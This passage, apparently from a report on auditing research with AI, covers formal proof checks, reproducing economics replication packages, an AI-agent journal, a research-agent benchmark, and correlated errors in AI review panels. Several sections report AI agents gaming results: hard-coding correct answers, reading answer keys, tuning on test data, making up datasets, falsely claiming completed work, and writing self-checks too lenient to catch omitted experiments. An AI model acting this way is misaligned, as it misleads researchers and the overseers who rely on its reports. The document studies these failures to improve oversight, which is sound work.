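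Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one lemma, the paper bounds derivatives of a solution using four additional derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. They do not claim that the paper's bound is false, and Lean's check of the main theorem is still valid. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger bound elsewhere cannot cite Lean as having verified it.

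They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. Because this result covers even extremely contrived texts, an auditor can infer little from it about how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

### OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company warned in its notes that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

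OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread to three papers and that he expected people to find more errors. The three withdrawals therefore do not measure the error rate. They made up 0.4% of the release after one day, and a specialist would need far longer than that to check many of the manuscripts.

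About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and Xena notes that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is very weak evidence that formal proofs work, because all three withdrawals came from the same mistake, and a mistake placed at random would have had a 55% chance of starting in a manuscript without code.

The presence of code also does not guarantee that Lean checked the advertised result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the release, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the claimed proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and checking part of a paper is still useful. But if a journal had cleared every manuscript with compiling Lean code, about 13% of these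 would have passed without a formal check of their main claim.

The sign error also suggests that auditors with limited time should check shared constructions first. An audit that treats each manuscript separately would count three flawed papers, although there was only one mistake. Checking the shared construction, in Lean or by hand, would have protected all three manuscripts. Even a perfect check of the later steps in a dependent paper would have missed the problem if it took the construction for granted.

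## Audits that run the code and the data

Empirical research has no check as strong as a Lean proof, but many authors now release their data and code, so an auditor can run the code and see whether it produces the published numbers. This checks more than the scripts that helped Claude Code find planted numerical errors, because those scripts used only the text of the paper.

### What a manuscript cannot reveal

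In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. They also objected to the omission of some years and to how the average weighted countries. With all three changes, average growth was 2.2% a year. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) lists the paper among widely cited and politically important ones in which replication exposed problems.

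Someone had to look inside the spreadsheet to find the formula, because the paper didn't show it and running the spreadsheet reproduces the published −0.1%.

Released files can also contradict a paper. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an American company's attempt to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. One paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Another had a table of reliability scores for an AI judge that appeared nowhere in the code.

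Unreported analyses are even harder to detect. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that run experiments and write them up. Both chose which experiments to report based partly on how the experiments scored on the test data, which researchers are supposed to hold back for a final evaluation. The reported score is then likely to be too high, for the same reason that the best of ten tools on a benchmark looks better than it is. The systems also sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in the papers they wrote.

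Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether papers had such flaws. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the code and the logs of the whole process. Both the systems and the auditing model are old now, but a better model would still not find a discarded experiment in a paper that never mentions it.

The problem may grow as coding agents make it easy to try hundreds of versions of an analysis. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) proposes logging every version and testing the selected one on data not used in the search. Auditors can also compare a paper with its pre-registered plan. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines AI tools for this task.

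### The replication packages of 4,452 economics articles

Earlier studies of reproducibility mostly covered dozens or hundreds of articles. In September 2026, Schwartz and colleagues reported on 4,452 articles. They downloaded every available replication package (the data and code that accompany an article) for work published since 2000 in the five top-ranked general economics journals. They used a language model to try to reproduce the calculations in each package, compare the results with the published ones, and test how sensitive the results were to small changes in the data. They also used it to look for better ways to do the calculations and for possible extensions.

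The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles (78%) or their appendices. The figure can't be read as a count of wrong articles, because the abstract and introduction combine discrepancies of every kind and state no minimum size. They also don't report how many flags a person confirmed or how many affected an article's main result.

The 78% could come from very few mismatches. Suppose an article has 300 numbers that the workflow can compare, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of failing to match. The chance of at least one mismatch is

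$$1 - 0.995^{300} \approx 0.78.$$

One mismatched number in 200 would therefore be enough. This is only an illustration, since real mismatches probably cluster when one wrong setting changes a whole table.

A mismatch also doesn't show who made the mistake. The authors may have mistyped a number or released an outdated script, a newer version of the statistical software may round differently, or the model may have misinterpreted the code. Schwartz and colleagues say that reproducing the results is partly a check on the workflow's own understanding. They say the work is ongoing and that improvements from individual cases feed back into the results for all the articles, so the total may change.

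An earlier study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), looks much more favorable. It reports that human teams could fully reproduce over 85% of results in 110 economics and political science papers. This figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the 78%, because many articles with a wrong number in an appendix will still pass a check of their main estimates.

Brodeur and colleagues also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. If the 85% is also roughly a share of papers, at least one paper in ten had code that was wrong but still produced the published result. An auditor that only compares outputs would clear all of these papers, as it would the Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet.

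One way around this is to write new code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) give AI agents the original data and a description of the methods but hide the paper, its code and its results. The agents write their own analysis, and a program compares it with the original table cell by cell. A bug in the original code should show up as a difference, because the agents have no reason to repeat it. A vague description of the methods or a bug in the agents' code would also produce a difference, so a further step tries to trace each one to its cause.

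In sensitivity tests of 1,908 articles, Schwartz and colleagues found that removing a single unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of them. A change that large would turn an effect of 2 negative or raise it above 4. But an article may report dozens of estimates, and a tiny change in one close to zero can exceed 100%. An estimate that goes from 0.01 to −0.01 has changed by 200%, but nobody's conclusion would change. Judging whether a fragile estimate matters to an article's conclusions requires reading the article.

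### A journal run by AI agents

For twelve weeks in 2026, 936 AI agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and paid for the computing but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or probed fairly small language models so that agents could check any result by running code. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing preprints, led the project and its preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes the agents as reliable checkers when they run the code.

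The evidence comes mainly from a journal that one of the laboratories founded. Its AI referees read only the text of submissions. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, which would be a respectable score on a seeded-error benchmark, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all submissions are broken, a paper these referees object to has a 52% chance of being broken (11 out of 21), up from 50% before the review.

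The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees objected to it. According to the journal's editor, also an AI agent, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A referee could reasonably complain about a disclosed weakness, but an editor who rejected papers because of such complaints would be punishing authors for honesty.

While the referees were out of computing credit, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, another gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7%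 to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The editor found these problems by reading the code before anyone ran it. Having the files mattered more here than running them. Running the third program would have produced the excellent results that the submission reported.

Running code mattered more for sorting the referees' criticisms. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the submitted data.

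| Referee's rating | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the criticisms that referees rated as major did not overturn the paper's main conclusion, though some may have been correct about a lesser point. Of the 101 criticisms that did overturn a main conclusion, the referees had rated nearly a quarter as minor. An editor with only the referees' text could not have identified these. The scripts also need checking, because a badly written test can make a sound conclusion look wrong.

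Maier also reports that agents recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. But this check can miss flaws in the code that produced the files. If a script replaces failures with correct answers, the files will contain those answers, and the recomputed finding will match the reported one. The project provides no recall figure for execution either, since nobody knows how many flaws the 936 studies contain.

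Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work. Two Gemini models made that judgment by comparing 202 agent papers with human preprints, reading only the text. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication.

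### Claims that only the logs could refute

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, tests AI agents on research that nobody had done before. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers with code and logs. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which required among other things that every number trace back to a log.

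The table lists overlapping kinds of integrity failure. The right-hand column is based on the nature of each defect. The counts do not record where the judge, GPT-6 Astra, first noticed the problem.

| Defect | Papers | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | Code |
| Numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Logs and result files |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Logs and result files |
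| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Mostly code and logs |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Sometimes the paper alone |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Logs, or the earlier paper |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Code |

A reader with only the manuscript would have a fair chance of catching the misleading comparisons and perhaps the misreported baselines, which together affect at most 36 papers. The reader would miss the three most common defects unless the paper contradicted itself. For example, one agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment but had run nine.

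Like the models that wrote the policy papers, the agents checked their own work. Lee and colleagues relaunched each agent up to five times to review what it had done. They inspected the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient self-checks in 58.

In one of these, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the first. The check ran correctly and reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, but it missed the four omitted experiments because nobody had compared the list with the original plan.

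The figure of 114 depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions, in a somewhat different software set-up. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Each judge was very consistent with itself, so repeating the audit with the same model would not have revealed the disagreement. Nobody has settled which judge was right where they differed. Both, however, ranked OpenAI's agents cleanest and the open-weight agents least clean.

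### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand to see whether the agents had invented data. Excluding numbers that were not results, 158 had proper support in the files and 53 did not. Forty-seven of the 53 were real numbers reported as something else, such as a standard deviation given as a mean or the baseline's score given as the new method's. The other six were not in the files, though some of them came from earlier literature.

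This defeats the most obvious automatic check, which is to search the files for each published number. In the two samples, the search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares labels. Let $C$ be the set of words around a number in the paper and $E$ the set of words that label an entry in the result files. The score is

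$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|\,|C|}},$$

which is high when the two share many words and the entry's label has few others. The program certifies a number if the score reaches 0.12 and beats the scores of decoys, which are nearby false values. A reported entropy of 0.8749 scored 0.38, because the matching entry has "half_chain_entropy_bits" in its label, and no decoy did as well. The 0.1000 scored 0.11 and failed.

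The program certified 85 of the hand-checked numbers, and 78 of these were properly supported. But it declined to certify many others, and in both samples most of those were properly supported too. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all of the supported numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. Among numbers not used to tune the methods, both accepted 52, and 51 of these were properly supported.

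Running a paper's code can confirm a result more convincingly than it can refute one. This is almost the reverse of a search for counterexamples, which can prove a theorem wrong but provides little evidence if it finds none. Code rarely reproduces a published table to three decimal places by accident, so a match in the right place is strong evidence that the code produced the number, but a mismatch has many innocent explanations. In the audit of conference papers that 程 describes, agents reproduced at least 80% of the claims in only 8 of the 92 papers with enough claims to test, but some of the code lacked essential files, and four papers relied on models no longer online.

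A journal could therefore have a program confirm the numbers it can trace and send the rest to a person, without treating them as suspect. Talking with the auditor may help that person. In a trial of *DiscoveryAgent*, a participant pointed to a figure that supported a number the AI auditor had flagged. The auditor then determined that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its mistaken claim.

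### What a successful run leaves open

A certified number can still come from a bad experiment. A ledger linked 1.92 million numbers reported in the 936 studies to output files, but interpretation was the studies' weakest point, according to Maier. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 2 is not significant, but it is compatible with anything from about −2 to 6. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server and described the result as a "collapse" of AI self-improvement. Rerunning the plotting code would not have caught this mistake, because it would have produced the same plot.

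The same goes for choosing the analysis. Herndon and colleagues' objection to the weights in the debt study was a matter of judgement, unlike their objection to the missing rows. Rerunning a regression with other weights shows how much the weights change the result, but not which weights are right.

Running the code also doesn't test whether the data are genuine. If someone altered or made up the data before releasing them, the code will still run and return the published numbers. In 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a widely discussed paper on AI in materials research. Rerunning the analysis could not have exposed that problem.

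Going back to the original data helps when it is public. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Muravyev, who used an AI pipeline to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases, without relying on the authors' files. He also re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from later years, which tests whether a finding holds up as well as whether the authors calculated it correctly. But stock prices are unusual because anyone with access to the database can look them up again. For a survey or a laboratory experiment, the auditor would have to ask the researchers who collected the data or the participants who provided it.

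## Eight models reviewing the same conference submissions

Checking an AI auditor's findings takes expert time. The audits of the APE papers and of Saez and Zucman's work both used other AI models to do the checking. If models from different companies make different mistakes, a panel of them could correct one another and perhaps work without human supervision.

Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested this idea on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. Their panels had up to eight models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues took the panels through the four stages of a conference review and compared them with the human record at each one. Reviewers first write independent reviews, then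 the authors reply in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews, decides whether to accept it.

In this study, a "weakness" can be a faulty proof, a missing comparison or a dull idea, so the results don't measure the share of errors that models catch. They do show whether different models tend to go wrong on the same papers, which matters just as much for an audit.

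### What the panel was worth

Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. This fits the finding that judges prefer AI reviews to human ones. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and their pooled reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses the human reviewers raised.

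A standard formula shows how eight reviewers can be worth only three. Suppose each reviewer's score differs from the right one by a random error, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation $\rho$. Averaging $n$ such scores is as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

scores with independent errors. If $\rho$ is 0, eight reviewers count as eight. If $\rho$ is 1, they all make the same error and count as one. For eight to count as 2.4 to 3.0, $\rho$ must be between 0.24 and 0.33.

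With correlations that high, adding more models soon stops helping. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so even a hundred models of this kind would be equivalent to only three or four human reviewers. This calculation simplifies by treating human errors as independent. People share blind spots too, but Wei and colleagues found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

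A large machine learning conference gives each paper roughly three or four reviewers, so the panel's scores are respectable for something so cheap. The weaknesses it missed are more worrying. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a project page from Carnegie Mellon University, reports a similar gap for a panel of three older models. Those models commented on most of the same parts of a paper as the human reviewers but made only about half of the same specific criticisms. Their reviews also overlapped with one another far more than the human reviews did.

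### Eight reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose that each of eight reviewers misses 40% of weaknesses. If they miss them independently, the chance that all eight miss the same one is

$$0.4^8 \approx 0.0007,$$

or less than 0.1%. Now suppose instead that 33% of weaknesses are invisible to every model, and that the models miss the others independently, often enough to bring each model's total to 40%. One reviewer does equally well in both cases, but a panel does not.

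| Reviewers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 33.7% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 33.1% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 33.0% |

With a shared blind spot, the second model helps a little and the other six do almost nothing.

Eight fully independent reviewers would also miss 33% to 47% of the weaknesses between them if each missed about 90%, perhaps because each wrote only a few comments, so this figure alone does not prove that the models share a blind spot. The correlated scores are better evidence that the models err together. Pooling also worked much better on Litvak's planted errors, of which all the systems together missed only 7%. Human reviewers' complaints often depend on judgement or knowledge of a field, so they may be harder for models to reproduce than planted errors.

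A shared blind spot makes a unanimous clean report much less informative than it looks. If 300 of 1,000 papers have one serious error each and auditors raise no false alarms, a clean report from one auditor that misses 40% of errors lowers the chance that a paper is flawed from 30% to 14.6%. Eight independent clean reports would lower it to 0.03%. Eight clean reports from models with the shared blind spot in the table lower it only to 12.4%, which is 2.2 percentage points below the result from one report.

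### Why models err together

Models also make similar errors outside peer review. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models with the same maker or the same architecture. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, which is a problem for a journal that assembles its panel from the best models on the market.

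Some of this could be because certain questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that a measure of agreement between models fell from 0.498 to a correlation of about zero after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. The study is self-published and lists a bot as co-author, so it deserves less weight than the others. Difficulty also can't fully explain the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues' panel left out. At least one human reviewer had noticed each of them, so if they were hard to find, they were hard for models in particular. An editor gets the same eight clean reports whether the models missed an error because they are alike or because it was hard for all of them.

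*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that recent models treat a paper as a single unit, while human reviewers weigh the main body and the appendix differently. The models therefore fill their reviews with complaints about appendices. This pattern held across recent models and conferences, but earlier models did not show it. The comparison used human and AI reviews of different papers, and some of the complaints were about real problems. Still, if eight models object to the same appendix, an editor could easily mistake a shared habit for eight separate discoveries.

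The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews from the 2026 ICLR conference and describes a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much, both on a given paper and across papers. It also found that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If the same rewriting works on all eight models in a panel, the panel protects against it no better than a single model would.

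Human committees can have this problem even if nobody decides to use an AI panel. As UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* points out, reviewers who privately consult similar models will make correlated errors. An editor who received three such reviews would reasonably assume they were independent.

### The same model, ten times

An even easier way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again. A team at the University of Auckland led by Zongrui Yang had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. According to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for only 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%.

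Voss considers this a failure at the most basic task of a reviewer, but ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If a model gives a paper its usual score with probability $a$ each time, independently, then

$$a^{10} = 0.565,$$

and $a$ is about 0.94. On this simple model, which treats every paper as equally stable, a single review by GPT-6 Sol gives the usual score 94% of the time. The other two models would do so nearly 90% of the time. Scores also rarely moved far. Depending on the model, they stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

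A one-point change matters only to papers near the acceptance borderline. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) counted how many papers crossed that line when models reviewed them again. One of 24 papers crossed it with Claude Opus 5.5 and five with Gemini 3.8 Flash, while two GPT models gave every paper the same rating as before. The test used a four-level scale, which leaves less room for small changes than a finer one.

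Random variation of this kind is also the easiest fault to fix, because averaging several reviews removes most of it. But a consistent reviewer is not necessarily a useful one. In Hamroun's test of published articles, one model recommended major revision or rejection for all 200, which would give an editor little help in telling stronger articles from weaker ones.

Another, more lenient model in that test did so for only 17.5% of the articles. Differences in leniency can make a panel look more independent than it is. If one model scores every paper two points lower than another, the two never give a paper the same score, but they rank the papers identically and overrate the same bad ones.

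### Reading one another's reviews

Wei and colleagues examined whether the models corrected one another, as people on a committee are supposed to do. For example, one reviewer might explain why a proof fails, and another who had missed the problem would lower their score. The study found that reading the other reviews moved the models' ratings closer together but not closer to the human ratings. The models' shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision.

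Suppose four models give a paper scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and human reviewers think it deserves a 4. After the models read one another's reviews, their scores become 6, 6, 7 and 7. The range has shrunk from three points to one, but the average is still 6.5. An editor who treated the narrower range as a sign of reliability would become more confident in a score that was no closer to the human reviewers' 4.

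Human discussion has a similar defect. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites research on grant reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health, in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them, because each panel reached its own consensus. AI panels built from the same eight models would probably reach the same consensus every time, so a journal using several of them would lose the variety of judgments it gets from several human panels.

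Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity in the instructions. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Newsroom America suggests having each model assess the primary evidence separately before anyone reconciles the results. This would prevent models from copying one another's conclusions, but it wouldn't help with errors each had made on its own.

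### Nine AI decision-makers

Some proposals give the final decision to an AI as well. To test this, Wei and colleagues gave the reviews of each submission to nine AI adjudicators acting as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine used the AI reviews to recommend accepting a paper the conference had rejected, but a majority agreed with the rejection when they read the human reviews.

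If nine independent adjudicators each disagreed with the conference's decision 30% of the time, all nine would disagree with it on about one submission in 50,000. But these adjudicators read the same reviews, so some of their agreement is reasonable. If a chair rejected a paper despite three glowing reviews, nine careful readers of those reviews might all want to accept it.

The comparison between 11.2% and 5.8% also favors the human reviews because the area chair had read them before deciding. An adjudicator who reads the same reviews has the chair's own evidence and should reach the chair's decision more easily. Separating this advantage from the quality of the reviews would require a second set of human reviews that the chair had never seen. If adjudicators contradicted the conference as often with those as with the AI reviews, the quality of the AI reviews would not explain the gap.

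A conference's decision is an unreliable standard. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites estimates that a paper accepted at ICLR in 2017 had a 75% chance of being accepted again, compared with 66% in 2020. The adjudicators may well have been right in some of the cases where all nine disagreed with the conference.

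The 11.2% still shows a weakness in one popular form of supervision, in which a person looks only at the cases where the AIs disagree. That person would never see these submissions, because the adjudicators agreed on them. A better design would also send the editor a random sample of the unanimous cases. If the editor overturned many of them, the journal would know that it couldn't safely skip human review when the AIs agree.

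### What human reviewers did not mention

The main measure of omissions counts points in the human reviews that the models left out. Its weakness is that the human reviews can be incomplete, and models get no credit for concerns that no human raised.

Suppose a paper has ten real weaknesses. The human reviewers raise five of them, and the models raise three of those five and four of the others. The study would correctly report that the models missed 40% of the human-raised weaknesses. But the models found seven of the ten and the humans found five, so the models were the better auditors of this paper. A journal would most want the four extra findings from an AI, since its human reviewers had missed them.

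How often this happens depends on how many of the AI-only concerns are right. In the Carnegie Mellon comparison, the three AI reviewers were correct on 82% to 86% of their points, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the lowest-rated one. Their points were also more significant on average than those of either human. These figures cover all the points the AI reviewers raised, and the ones that no human shared could be less reliable, but it is unlikely that most of them were worthless.

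The human reviews also contain mistakes, such as misreadings of a paper or demands for an experiment it didn't need. Some of the weaknesses counted as missed will be mistakes of this kind, which the models were right to leave out. A language model decided which weaknesses the panel had covered, though Wei and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotations. The language model judges that Zubeldia and colleagues used credited the auditor every time they disagreed with a human. If this judge has the same bias, the panel missed slightly more than the study reports.

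Training-data contamination could also have made the panel look better. Conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, and *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* avoided older papers because models have probably seen both the papers and the reviews in training. Some of the eight models may therefore have been trained on the criticisms that the study compared their reviews with, and the panel still left out at least a third of those criticisms.

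To find out whether people or models missed more, experts could judge every weakness that either side raised for a random sample of the papers, without knowing which side raised it. This would show which real errors only people found and which only the models found. If people found few real errors that the models missed, the case for leaving the panel unsupervised would be much stronger. Wei and colleagues consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but for now they advise against relying on an AI panel to score papers without human involvement.

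## How reviewers, editors and authors come to rely on AI reviews

A conference that follows Wei and colleagues' advice keeps people in the process, but the audit is still unsupervised in practice if a referee passes on an AI's objections without checking them, or skims a paper because an AI found nothing wrong with it. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was the first large conference to show its referees an AI review of every paper.

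### An AI review for 22,977 papers

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system they built for AAAI. All 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run Python code to check calculations. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

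People made all the decisions. The AI reviews were labeled as such, gave no scores or recommendations, and replaced no human reviewer. Senior committee members and area chairs could read them when deciding which papers advanced to a second round, and authors whose papers advanced could reply. Another model checked the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or text that revealed an author's name, and the organizers inspected what it flagged. That model did not have the papers, so it could not check whether the criticisms were true.

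Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. On a five-point scale, they rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38). These ratings are compatible, because a reviewer who makes more comments has more chances both to find errors and to make them. But the ratings come from volunteers and measure only opinions about accuracy.

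Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to the same model. They did not report false positives. On errors of significance, such as wrong claims about how a paper relates to earlier work, the system's dedicated stage caught 82 of 154, but the final review mentioned only 69. A referee who read only that review would not have learned from it about at least 13 errors the system had detected.

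### Whether the AI reviews changed anyone's mind

Nobody directly measured how the AI reviews influenced human reviewers. Biswas and colleagues asked committee members whether the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 13.8% agreed while 55.6% disagreed. If the 13.8% figure held for two reviewers on every paper, the AI reviews changed more than 6,000 evaluations. The true number could be higher, because people often don't notice what has influenced them, or lower, if people whose views had changed were more likely to respond. Only 12 of the questionnaires about AI reviews came from area chairs.

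Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group. Giving AI reviews to a random half of the papers would have shown how much the reviews changed scores and acceptances, but not whether referees relied on them too much. A referee who lowers a score after an AI finds a real gap in a proof has relied on the AI properly. Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which of the AI's findings were wrong.

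Biswas is now running a randomized experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2026. According to NeurIPS, participating reviewers work unaided on some papers and can consult an AI assistant on others, with either minimal or more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. No results have appeared yet.

### Feedback on the reviewer instead of the paper

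Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested a more cautious use of AI in a large randomized trial at the 2025 ICLR conference, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* Their system commented on referees' reviews. It flagged vague criticisms for referees to make specific, passages in the paper that might already answer their questions, and unprofessional remarks. It did not look for new errors in the paper. The feedback arrived about an hour after a referee submitted a review, and only that referee and the program chairs could see it.

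Referees updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version in 89 cases. The comparison covered only reviews in which referees had adopted most of the suggestions, so it is weak evidence of the average effect.

The trial had a control group, so it could measure influence on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not rule out an effect. With roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 percentage points in the acceptance rate to a rise of 3.3.

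This design avoids the most obvious kind of over-reliance, because the referee has already formed an opinion and the AI adds no criticisms of its own. It also gives up most of what an AI auditor could contribute, since a system that only asks for clearer wording can't help a referee who has missed a false theorem.

### Reviews that referees did not write

Many referees use AI even when the conference doesn't offer it. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined the reviews for ICLR 2026 and judged 15,899 of them, or 21%, to be fully AI-generated. Pangram benefits from finding a lot of AI text, but it also ran its detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the detector classified none of them as fully AI-generated.

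If those reviews were spread at random across papers, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have at least one written entirely by AI ($1 - 0.79^4$), and about 20% would have two or more. An area chair could mistake multiple AI reviews of the same paper for independent opinions.

Copying an AI's score could also distort decisions. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had GPT-5 review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. Its scores averaged 6.8, while human reviewers' scores averaged 4.3. Replacing one of four typical human scores with one from GPT-5 would raise a paper's average by about 0.6 points, and the scores of accepted and rejected papers differed by only about 1.5 points. However, a referee who borrows an AI's text may still choose the score. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, also found that fully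 AI-written reviews give higher scores, which barely track the paper's quality.

ICLR's rules already covered this. In response to the complaints, its chairs said that anyone who uses a language model must disclose it and take responsibility for its output. They also said that reviewers who post false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The chairs used AI detectors to find suspicious reviews, but senior reviewers decided which ones were bad.

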